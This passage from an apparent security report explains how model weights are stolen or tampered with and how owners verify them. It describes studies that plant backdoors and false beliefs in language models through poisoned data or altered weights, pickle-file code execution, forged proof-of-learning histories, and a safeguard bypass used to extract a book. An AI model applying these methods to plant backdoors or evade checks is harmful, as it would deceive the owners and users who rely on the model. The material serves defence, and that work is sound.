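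Someone with the weights can calculate these probabilities directly, while many hosted services hide them. But most of the books in the study showed little memorisation, and famous books are unusual because their text appears so often online. A support conversation that appears once in the training data is much safer than one that the firm's staff pasted into 50 tickets, or one repeated many times during fine-tuning. Extracting text doesn't always require a copy of the weights. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book nearly word for word through its ordinary interface, after bypassing its safeguards.

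Finally, the thief can test the copy in private for as long as they like. Each failed attempt to trick a hosted model costs money and may lead to a ban. A thief who has the weights can use a program to calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a chosen mistake, and can make millions of attempts without leaving a log on the owner's systems. If the owner is still running the same model, a trick that works on the copy will usually work on the original. This is most serious for models that make security decisions, such as screening payments for fraud. The owner can at least reduce this risk by retraining the model.

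### Prompts and datasets are separate losses

A thief may take only the model's weights, which contain just traces of the training data, or only the dataset. According to ITmedia, Google has found that spies and data thieves look for companies' training data, private prompts and document collections as well as their models. The prompts can be valuable on their own if they contain the instructions that make a general model useful for a particular business.

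Each loss calls for a different response. Uber had to notify its drivers, and retraining a model would not make their licence numbers secret again. Notion revoked API keys found in stolen conversations, which made those keys useless. If the support firm loses its adapter but not its dataset, it may have no customers to notify, but it should check what the adapter memorised because a thief might extract it. If it loses the dataset, the thief can train a similar adapter, so protecting the adapter file alone would not keep the firm's work secret.

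### The time it takes to copy

Large models take time to copy, which gives their owners a defence that owners of small files lack. A model of 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit (0.125 gigabytes) per second takes about 19 minutes. If the owner caps all outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte per second, copying it takes about 39 hours.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | Under a cap of 1 MB per second |
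| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter | 100 MB | Under 1 second | Under 2 minutes |
| 70-billion-parameter model, compressed to half a byte per parameter | 35 GB | About 5 minutes | About 10 hours |
| The same model at 2 bytes per parameter | 140 GB | About 19 minutes | About 39 hours |
| 1-trillion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter | 2,000 GB | About 4.4 hours | About 23 days |

The cap helps only if somebody stops the thief before the transfer ends. Railway needed about 26 hours to remove its intruder, long enough for a thief under this cap to take about 94 GB, two thirds of the 140 GB model. A thief who compressed the model first would have finished with 16 hours to spare, though the copy would have lost some quality. METR took three weeks to notice that someone was using its key. At 1 MB per second, a thief could take about 1,800 GB in that time, enough for any model in the table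 except the largest.

An outbound cap therefore protects owners of large models who also watch their traffic closely. It does almost nothing for a firm whose secret is an adapter, and it doesn't protect text. If the records of Uber's 150,000 drivers took up a kilobyte each, someone could copy them all out in two and a half minutes, even under the cap. These owners depend on limiting who can read the file at all, because the transfer would finish before anyone noticed it.

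The owner must place the cap on outgoing data at the boundary around the machines that train or serve the model, because those machines have to exchange weights quickly among themselves. A text service can usually work within a cap of 1 MB per second, which carries about 250,000 tokens per second at four bytes each, but a video service can't. A thief with a credential for the storage service can bypass the capped machines by downloading the file directly from storage or copying it to another account at the same cloud company. The owner has to close those routes with network limits on the storage itself.

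An intruder who controls a serving machine might still hide weights in the model's ordinary answers. In 2025, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proposed having a trusted system recompute answers to check that the model would have produced them, allowing for small numerical differences. On a model of 30 billion parameters, their method cut the information an attacker could hide to under 0.5% of the original amount, which slows the theft more than 200-fold. If that slowdown held for a 70-billion-parameter model whose answers left at 1 MB per second, stealing the weights would take almost 11 months instead of 39 hours. The method depends on the intruder not controlling the checking system.

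### Security levels for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, describes 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the attacker each should probably stop. Owners can start with it when deciding how much protection is enough.

| Level | Attacker | Rough effort RAND assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
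| 2 | Professional looking for an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisation on a standard operation | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

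RAND wrote the levels for frontier AI companies, but they can also help a smaller owner work out which attackers to expect. A support firm's adapter might justify level 2. The criminals behind LLMjacking probably fall at level 2 or 3, though RAND's estimates of people and time are less reliable now that one person can direct many AI agents. RAND doesn't certify anyone, so a provider's claim to have reached a level is only as reliable as the evidence for it.

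RAND's early recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can read them. On a managed platform, the owner can delete old checkpoints and remove its own staff's access, but the provider decides how many of its employees and machines can open the remaining copies.

Frontier laboratories have published some of what they do to protect model weights. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said that it limits the rate of traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights and requires a second person to authorise access to them. It wanted a thief to either trigger an alarm with a fast transfer or spend so long on a slow one that staff would notice. Anthropic does not claim that the standard stops the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders. The Financial Times reported in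 July 2025 that OpenAI blocked internet connections unless someone had explicitly approved them. Blocking unapproved connections protects small files as well as large ones, which a limit on transfer speed does not. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as updated in 2025, uses RAND's security levels to recommend stronger security for models with more dangerous abilities. These accounts all come from the companies themselves or the press, and outsiders have little way to test them.

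Two-person approval can reduce the risk from stolen staff credentials. In the earlier example of 200 credentials that can each open a model's storage, the chance that someone steals at least one in a year is about 18%. If opening the storage takes any two of them, the chance that someone steals enough to open it falls to under 2%. This second figure assumes that the thefts are independent, which they often are not. The attacker who struck LiteLLM in October held two engineers' tokens. The second approval therefore has to come from a separate device and use a proof that is never held on the first person's computer.

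Two people can't approve every load by a serving machine, so an intruder who controls the machine can still read the weights. The owner can reduce this risk by letting the machine's identity load the model but not export it, and by having two people approve any change to that rule. An intruder can still copy the weights from the machine's memory, but the limit on outbound data slows the theft.

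## Permission to change a model

An intruder who changes a model only has to upload a file or edit one already in storage, whereas a thief who copies a large model has to get it out past the owner's limits and alarms. A cap on outgoing traffic therefore gives no protection against tampering. The owner then goes on serving the altered model to real users.

### What there is to change

Write access to a model can mean permission to change its weights or other things that affect its answers, such as the tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens the model processes, and the prompt template, the fixed text that a platform wraps around each question. The template often includes the owner's instructions.

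| What the intruder alters | What the intruder gains | What traces remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Influence over every model that later trains on it | The altered examples, which anyone can read, and a write in the storage log |
| Training code | Control of the training machine, its credentials and the model it produces | A change in the code's version history, under the stolen account's name |
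| Checkpoint | A hidden change that the rest of the training may weaken | A file that no longer matches what the job saved |
| Stored weights | Control of the model's behaviour from the next time a machine loads it | A file that differs from the original, and a write in the storage log |
| Adapter | The same, with a much smaller file to prepare and upload | The same |
| Tokenizer or prompt template | New instructions or garbled input, with no change to the weights | A small file that is easy to compare with an earlier copy |
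| Registry entry | A switch to an old, weaker version or to a planted one | A version change in the registry's history, and any planted file |
| Serving program | Sight of every prompt and answer, and the power to rewrite them | Altered program files and perhaps unfamiliar network connections |

Most of these traces exist only if the owner keeps old copies and the platform logs access to storage, which several smaller clouds don't.

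The traces of a change can also be somewhere the owner doesn't check. In a test on SageMaker, Hawkins needed read and write access to the storage but only read access to SageMaker. Hawkins put the altered file in the location the registry already listed, so the registry entry didn't change, and an owner who checked only the registry would have found nothing wrong. Hawkins suggests an alert for any account that lists the models, downloads a file and uploads one from the same internet address within 24 hours. A data scientist could do the same on a normal working day, so someone has to follow up each alert.

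### Four kinds of change

Sabotage makes a model worse at its job, as the dropout attack did with pictures of apples. If the damage is large, the owner's ordinary tests will reveal it. A backdoor, like the one that made a model misread stop signs that had a sticker on them, takes effect only when an input contains the attacker's trigger.

A targeted false belief needs no trigger. The model gives the same chosen wrong answer to everyone who asks about a certain subject, such as which of two printers is more reliable, and otherwise behaves normally. The owner will find it only by asking about that subject. An attacker can also make a model file run code when a machine loads it. This is an attack on the machine, and it may leave the model's answers unchanged.

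### A backdoor in a programming model

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the theft of a credential with write access. In its scenario, an attacker supplies a tampered model, and an unsuspecting developer trains it further as an agent that fixes software bugs. The model was meant to send the project's environment variables to the attacker when it read the trigger, a short comment in a code file.

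Zhan and colleagues implanted the backdoor by training three open models, of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 2,345 pairs of examples. In each pair, one example contained the trigger and the malicious response, and the other had neither. Immediately after this training, the attack worked in all 100 test cases on each model. To simulate what a developer might do next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless examples of the same kind of work, which cut the success rate to 8%, 20% and 7%. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, left it at 7%, 20% and 8%.

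A success rate of 20% is still dangerous, because a programming agent reads many files. If each encounter with the trigger is independent, the attacker has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten encounters (1 − 0.8¹⁰). When the researchers prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to make the backdoor last, the attack still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning.

In a variant with the trigger placed as early as possible, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With only 100 test cases, the increase could be due to chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it is reproducible. The experiment is better evidence that reinforcement learning fails to remove a backdoor than that it strengthens one.

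The tampering with the largest model failed as a covert attack, because any owner who reran a standard set of 300 programming tasks would have noticed the drop in performance. The clean model solved 33.7% of the tasks, and the tampered one solved 6.7%.

### A false belief

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), now somewhat dated, tested whether poisoned training data could plant false beliefs in a model. The researchers trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. For this test, they chose 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones and wrote 50 questions about each. They put 40 of the 50 questions on each comparison into invented conversations in which the assistant always preferred the chosen product or gave the wrong fact, and kept the other ten for testing. They counted the attack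 as a success when the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative.

The false beliefs still had a measurable effect after the researchers trained the models to be helpful and harmless assistants, as a normal developer would. One model said that Texas was slightly smaller than California and made up an area for each. Texas is more than one and a half times as large as California.

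Zhang and colleagues altered the training data, not the finished weights. An intruder who can replace the weights could copy the model, fine-tune it on similar conversations and upload the result. That would probably take far fewer than the 100 million poisoned tokens in their experiment, because no clean training would follow.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a related technique to produce a much more dangerous result. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they wrote documents that looked like ordinary technical notes and stated as fact that a certain command belonged with folder names containing the word "anthropic". The command downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The false belief works as a backdoor, and its trigger can occur naturally on the victim's computer.

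Again the poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, and clean training then turned the models into agents that type commands. The test requests all used folder names absent from the poison. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of these requests. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the 32-try figure was 10.5%. Counting one success in 32 tries can make the attack look more reliable than it is, since an average success rate of about 8% per try could produce the 92.7% figure.

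After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Unlike the tampering by Zhan and colleagues, this tampering would therefore have passed an ordinary quality check. The attack worked better on larger models, with its success rate rising from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Three small models are too few to predict how the attack would work on a frontier model.

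### A model file that runs code

Many older models are in the pickle format, which Python programs use to save objects. A pickle file can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. Hawkins and his colleagues used this in their tests of SageMaker and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning. They downloaded a registered model, added code to its pickle file and put the file back. When the platform next loaded the model to serve it, the code gave them control of the serving machine. An attacker with that control can read the questions sent to the model and its answers, and use any credentials the machine holds.

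Some newer models need code for a different reason. Their designs are too unusual for standard software to run, so their makers publish Python programs alongside the weights. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted these models on five public platforms. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) relied on custom code. The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, while all of the few dozen repositories on PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab relied on it.

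A percentage of repositories is weak evidence of how often people load them, and the count leaves out pickle files, so it understates how many model files could run code. Hugging Face's software runs a repository's programs only if the user turns on a setting, but Siddiq and colleagues found that some developers thought the setting only let the software read descriptive information. Of the five platforms, only Hugging Face scans uploads thoroughly, and none fully isolates the code while it runs.

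An intruder who takes over a respected model maker's account could therefore reach the computers of everyone who downloads the next version. Newer formats such as Safetensors, which hold only numbers, prevent the pickle attack, but they don't protect against a backdoor or a false belief, because those are also stored as numbers.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers usually train a model further to make it safe and helpful, which might remove earlier tampering. In the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, the effects of three out of four attacks lasted through this stage. The fourth attack, whose effects did not last, was meant to make the model obey harmful requests, the behaviour that safety training works against most directly.

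More recent results differ on whether later training removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on pairs of better and worse answers switched off a backdoor introduced during fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) covers a training run shared by several parties, one of which inserts a backdoor by tampering with the layers it controls. The backdoor worked up to 94% of the time on a 1-billion-parameter model, and more than 60% of the time after safety training. When the attacker added the whole change at the start instead of gradually, safety training erased the backdoor.

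Training against a backdoor's exact behaviour is more reliable, but the owner has to know what the backdoor does to write the training examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo that made it switch from English to German. About 100 German questions with English answers were enough to cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and similar training cut it almost to zero on an open model with 6.9 billion parameters.

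An owner therefore can't count on later training to remove a backdoor, though it often helps. Whether a backdoor survives training matters most when an intruder tampers with data or checkpoints. If the intruder instead replaces the weights after safety training, the backdoor doesn't have to survive any training unless the owner trains the model again.

### Poisoned web pages and stolen write access

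An outsider can influence a model without any credential by publishing text that its developer later collects from the web. A study by Souly and colleagues, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the attacker does not need to supply a fixed percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that this was necessary, which would have meant an enormous amount of text for a large model.

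The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document consisted of a stretch of normal text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

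The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

Making a model produce gibberish is an easy and fairly harmless goal. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the study does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data. Later work by Hu and colleagues narrows this gap a little. Their 4-billion-parameter model still sometimes issued the malicious command when only one token in 200,000 was poison, or about 500,000 poison tokens in total.

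Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a particular text into a developer's training set, rather than the number of documents needed, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. A credential with write access to the training data removes this difficulty. It can also give access to the small, private datasets that companies use for fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the language-switching backdoor to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

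Suppose the support firm has 20,000 past conversations and an intruder alters 90 of them. An employee who read 100 at random would have about a 36% chance of reading at least one altered conversation, and would still have to recognise it as strange.

An intruder with write access to the finished weights can also choose the victim, test a backdoor on a private copy until it works without harming normal performance, and restore the original file after using the backdoor. The intruder can wait until the defender has finished testing the model before overwriting the stored weights. Anthropic considers data poisoning somewhat easier for the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and tests the model.

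Poisoning a web page still has one advantage over stealing write access, since a single page could affect every developer who collects it, while stolen access affects one owner or the customers of one platform.

### One engineer's credential

In 2020, Embrace the Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* gave an early demonstration of how little access an attacker needs to change a model. It describes its author's attacks on Husky AI, their own program for recognising photographs of huskies. In one exercise the attacker controls a machine learning engineer's laptop. Strong passphrases protect the engineer's login keys, but a helper program has already unlocked them to save typing. The attacker can use the keys to enter the production system and read or replace the model file.

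The series' list of threats includes someone who alters the file and later denies it. A stolen credential causes a related problem, because the log records the engineer's name, and an investigator has to work out whether the engineer or a thief made the change.

IBM's X-Force team has since found much the same on commercial platforms, in tests for paying clients. In the Azure test that Hawkins describes, the testers used a phishing message to get a data scientist's access token, which let them list the company's models, download one and upload an altered version. In another test, they started with a token for the company's code repository that someone had left on a shared drive. Without needing permission on any model, they edited a file in a training project, and an automated process collected the edit and ran it on the training machine.

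An attacker with stolen credentials can also alter training data. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, by Hawkins and Thompson, covers this among other attacks with stolen credentials on Azure, Google's Vertex AI and a smaller platform called BigML.

These tests prove that the attacks work at some companies. They don't show what share of companies are vulnerable, and a team that sells such tests has little reason to write about the clients it failed to break into. But the access that makes the attacks possible is ordinary. Data scientists download old models and upload new ones as part of their job, so their accounts can usually do both.

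A company can let data scientists upload models only to a trial area and give a different account permission to write to the storage that production machines use. An intruder who stole a data scientist's credential would then need a second one to change the model in production, unless the release process copies files from the trial area without checking them. Hawkins recommends a similar step, in which staff have a separate account that they use only for work on training systems.

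### The record of real tampering

In the breaches described so far, the confirmed tampering was with software, such as LiteLLM and the extension in Cursor's marketplace. The accounts of the Fireworks AI, Railway and Qubole breaches mention no altered weights.

Public model libraries have a longer record, but it is hard to interpret. Hawkins and Thompson mention an attack in which more than 100 models on Hugging Face contained code that gives an outsider remote control of the computer. They don't say whose accounts held the models. The attackers may have uploaded the models under their own names, which takes no stolen credential, rather than tampered with anyone else's work. Siddiq and colleagues searched the programs in about 45,000 repositories for known signs of malware. They found no clear evidence of hidden malicious code, and most matches were for things like file formats.

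Tampering with weights is probably rarer than theft. A criminal can sell a stolen key within hours, and code that steals passwords also pays sooner than a backdoor, which takes skill and makes money only if the victim uses the model for something worth attacking.

A lack of public reports is weak evidence that quiet attacks haven't happened. Suppose intruders had altered the models of ten companies, and each case independently had a 5% chance of being discovered and made public. The chance that none became public would be about 60%. If each had a 50% chance, because the tampering caused obvious faults or strange network traffic, it would be about 0.1%. The lack of reports would therefore be evidence against a wave of crude attacks, but very little evidence against careful backdoors, which ordinary tests miss.

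The chance of discovering an altered model is probably low, because investigators of a breach first ask what the intruder read or took. To detect a change, the owner must compare the stored file with a copy or signature that the intruder could not reach, and many owners have neither. A customer who learns that an intruder read its weights should therefore ask the provider whether the same credential also gave permission to change them.

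## Checking a model that someone else trained or stored

If a provider confirms that an intruder could have changed a model, the owner has to decide whether to keep using it. That decision depends on whether the stored file is the one the training job saved, whether the agreed training produced it, and whether it behaves as intended. Confirming one of these doesn't confirm the others.

| What happened | Same file? | Agreed training? | Intended behaviour? |
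| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The platform compressed the saved weights to save memory | No | Yes | Yes, or very nearly |
| The provider skipped half the training, and the model turned out well anyway | Yes | No | Yes |
| An intruder slipped poisoned examples into the owner's dataset before the job began | Yes | Yes | No |

The third case is the most dangerous, because a backdoored model passes two of the three checks.

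### Is this the file that was saved?

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, usually 256 bits long, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as a given file. The support firm from the earlier examples can therefore hash its adapter, keep the result on its own computer and hash the provider's copy months later. If the hashes match, the file hasn't changed. Even a 140-gigabyte model takes less than two and a half minutes to hash at one gigabyte per second.

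If the owner stores the hash next to the file, an intruder with write access can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. Nobody can forge the signature without the private key, so it can be stored beside the file.

Most models consist of several files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing program hashes each file and lists its path and hash in a manifest. The signer then signs the manifest. To check the model, a user verifies the signature, hashes every file again, and compares the results with the manifest. This also detects a swapped tokenizer or prompt template if the manifest lists it. The signature doesn't cover a template that the platform keeps in a separate system.

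In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released free software for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the release. The signing format now has a specification, which *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents. According to OpenSSF, the software handles models of any format and size. The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or a service called Sigstore. Sigstore issues a certificate lasting a few minutes to a signer who logs in with an existing account, and it records each signature in a public log.

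NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that, since March 2025, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models, has also adopted the signing format. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) sets out maturity levels for organisations that want to do the same.

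These catalogues distribute one developer's model to many strangers. A private adapter on a managed platform is harder to protect, because it is created on the platform's machines and the firm can sign only what the platform gives it. The platform could check the signature each time it loads the adapter, but an intruder who controls the serving machine could turn that check off. The firm needs hardware attestation to learn what a remote machine has loaded.

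An intruder who holds the signing key can give an altered model a valid signature. A hash that the owner recorded elsewhere still exposes the change, because it doesn't depend on the key. An owner who watches a public log of signatures will also see one it never made, though perhaps after customers have downloaded the file. Sigstore leaves no long-lived key to steal, but a thief with the signer's login can request a new certificate.

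An ordinary key pair with no log is worse, because after the theft the owner can't tell a signature it made last year from one the thief has backdated. The owner has to stop trusting the key and sign every model again, using copies it can verify in some other way.

A signature also doesn't detect tampering that happened before the model was signed. If a firm signs a model that was backdoored through poisoned training data, the signature will still verify. The firm can reduce this risk by hashing the dataset before uploading it and hashing each checkpoint as it appears. If an intruder later edits the data, its hash will no longer match. But matching hashes for the dataset and the weights don't prove that the platform trained those weights on that dataset.

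### Did the agreed training produce it?

An owner could train the model a second time and compare the weights. This doubles the cost, and the two sets rarely match exactly, because different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders and round them differently.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a check that takes less computation. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and records which examples it used at each step. A verifier then repeats the training between a few of the checkpoints, usually where the weights changed most. If each repetition ends close enough to the recorded checkpoint, the verifier accepts the whole history. Jia and colleagues intended the method mainly for ownership disputes, on the assumption that someone who had stolen a model could not invent a plausible history for it without doing most of the work of training.

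That theory turned out to be wrong. *“Adversarial Examples” for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) describes a forger who places fake checkpoints along a line from random weights to the stolen ones, then adjusts the training examples slightly so that each stretch of training the verifier repeats ends within its tolerance. A year later, a team that included several of the original proposers published forgeries that took less computation in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. These exploited the tolerance and the fact that the verifier checked only the largest changes. The same weaknesses would let someone invent an innocent training history for a model with a backdoor.

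Srivastava, Arora and Boneh later proposed controlling the rounding, so that repeating the training gives identical weights and the verifier doesn't have to allow for differences. But someone still has to repeat the training. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider this and the need to show the auditor private data the main drawbacks.

Cryptographic proofs of training avoid both problems. The trainer first publishes a commitment to the dataset and the weights, a short string that fixes their contents without revealing them. It then produces a proof that the agreed algorithm, run on that dataset, gives those weights. The verifier can check the proof in far less time than the training took, and a dishonest trainer has a negligible chance of passing. The trainer has to do extra computation, because the proof must cover every multiplication in the run.

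Liang and colleagues collected the costs of earlier systems, which the table combines with more recent results.

| System | What it proves | Model | Time to prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | A training run | About 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, after about an hour to commit |
| ZKAudit (2024) | One training step | 3.5 million weights | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step | 10.1 million weights | 14.7 minutes |
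| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) | One step of training an adapter | Adapters of two sizes | 17 to 31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | One evaluation of a finished model | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

Kaizen is the largest of the systems that prove ordinary training in full. At its speed, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 102 days for a model roughly 7,000 times smaller than one with 70 billion weights. Adapters are much more promising because the large model underneath stays fixed and the proof covers only the small updates. At the speeds reported in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days, and a laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. A firm that only needs to keep an adapter secret might accept that delay.

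The 13-billion-weight figure is for a different task. In Liang and colleagues' system, the trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks test questions, and the trainer proves how well the committed model did on them. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer can't tune the model to the test or substitute a better one. But the proof doesn't show how the model was made, and a backdoored model will pass if none of the questions contains the trigger. The team estimated the times by adding up separate measurements of each kind of operation on artificial inputs.

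Even a complete proof of training has two gaps. The first is that it shows the trainer used the committed dataset, so if an intruder poisoned the data before the commitment, the proof will be valid even though the model is bad. The second is the randomness used in training to set the initial weights and to decide which units to switch off at each step. Yuan and colleagues point out that auditing methods typically ignore these random choices, which lets their dropout attack evade detection.

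Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, plant a backdoor by changing only the random numbers used in training. They suggest that the owner could supply these numbers, that the trainer could prove it drew them fairly, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. For a firm that wrote its own training program, supplying the numbers itself is the simplest option. A firm that is paying for the provider's expertise may have no agreed program to check the work against.

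### Backdoors that no test can find

An owner who can't verify the file or the training can examine only the model's behaviour and weights. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that examining these may not be enough, even for an expert.

They compare two training programs. The honest one returns a classifier, a model that answers yes or no. The dishonest one returns a classifier and a secret backdoor key, with which its holder can alter any input slightly and flip the answer. Now give a tester a classifier from one of the two programs, without revealing which. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester is almost equally likely to raise the alarm in both cases:

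|Pr[alarm | backdoored] − Pr[alarm | honest]| ≤ negligible

A tester is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some power of n, a number that sets the level of security, such as key length. The difference is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one over any power of n.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers cannot detect it when they can only send inputs and read answers, like the customers of a hosted endpoint. It is white-box undetectable if testers cannot detect it even when they can also read every weight.

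The black-box construction works on any classifier and uses the same kind of digital signature that protects model files. The attacker generates a private and a public key and treats every input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and a space σ long enough for a signature. The attacker then adds to the network a small circuit that contains the public key.

1. When an input arrives, the circuit checks whether σ is a valid signature of w and y.
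2. If it isn't, the network gives its normal answer.
3. If it is, the network ignores everything else and gives the answer that y specifies.

To use the backdoor, the attacker sets y to the answer they want, signs w and y with the private key, and writes the signature into σ. In a photograph, they could do this by changing the last bit of a few hundred colour values, which nobody would see. An application form with six short fields may not have enough room for the signature.

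A tester who found any input on which the two networks disagree would have forged a signature. The proof therefore assumes only that secure signatures exist, which is true if there are one-way functions, calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. Almost all of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. Seeing the inputs an attacker uses doesn't help a tester find new ones, because one valid signature doesn't let anyone produce another.

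A tester who reads the weights could find this construction's checking circuit. That would tell them a backdoor exists but wouldn't enable them to trigger it.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make any network immune to gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. They run three copies of the network and use the majority's answer. Changing any one weight affects at most one copy and never changes that answer, so gradient descent has no direction in which to adjust the weight. An owner who had specified the architecture would notice that the network was three times the expected size.

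### When the tester can read the weights

The white-box result is much stronger but covers far fewer models. Its main example is a network with one hidden layer, whose weights keep their random starting values while the program trains only the output layer. Each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g is a list of random numbers, b is a random shift, and g·x is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and x.

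The attacker picks a secret list ω and draws each g so that g·ω is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding ω to any input then moves every cosine by about half a turn. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every hidden unit changes sign, and the final answer flips. To tell the tampered lists from ordinary random numbers, a tester would have to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A second version, for networks with a more common kind of hidden unit, relies instead on the assumed difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

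Training normally adjusts all the layers, so this hardly describes a modern model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof also needs a known random distribution to compare the weights with, and nobody has one for the weights of a pretrained model. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, find that in the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently produce inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does, so the key gives its holder no real advantage.

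Their own construction works for a class of deep networks and hides the backdoor even from a tester with unlimited computing power, up to a small error. The network's first layer must be random and frozen, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Anyone with the key can change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could help disguise a forbidden image as a permitted one. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, other researchers have recently adapted the sparse PCA version to pretrained image classifiers.

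*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) describes a way to backdoor language models that assumes the developer scrambles the model's code before release. This scrambling is far too slow to use today, and honest developers would have to apply it too. None of these white-box results therefore covers a language model trained in the usual way, but each extension since 2022 has moved closer to models that people use.

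"Undetectable" here means undetectable to a tester who has no clean copy of the file. An owner with a clean copy could expose any of these backdoors by comparing hashes. The theorem matters most when the attacker controlled the training, so no clean copy ever existed. If an intruder overwrites a finished model in storage, comparing hashes is enough to detect the change, and more demanding tests are unnecessary.

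### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner might be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

Their idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program usually adds numbers correctly but gets some sums, chosen by an attacker, wrong. To compute x + y, you can pick a random number u and use the program to compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two results. The u cancels out. The program is never given the original sum, only random-looking ones, which it usually gets right. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

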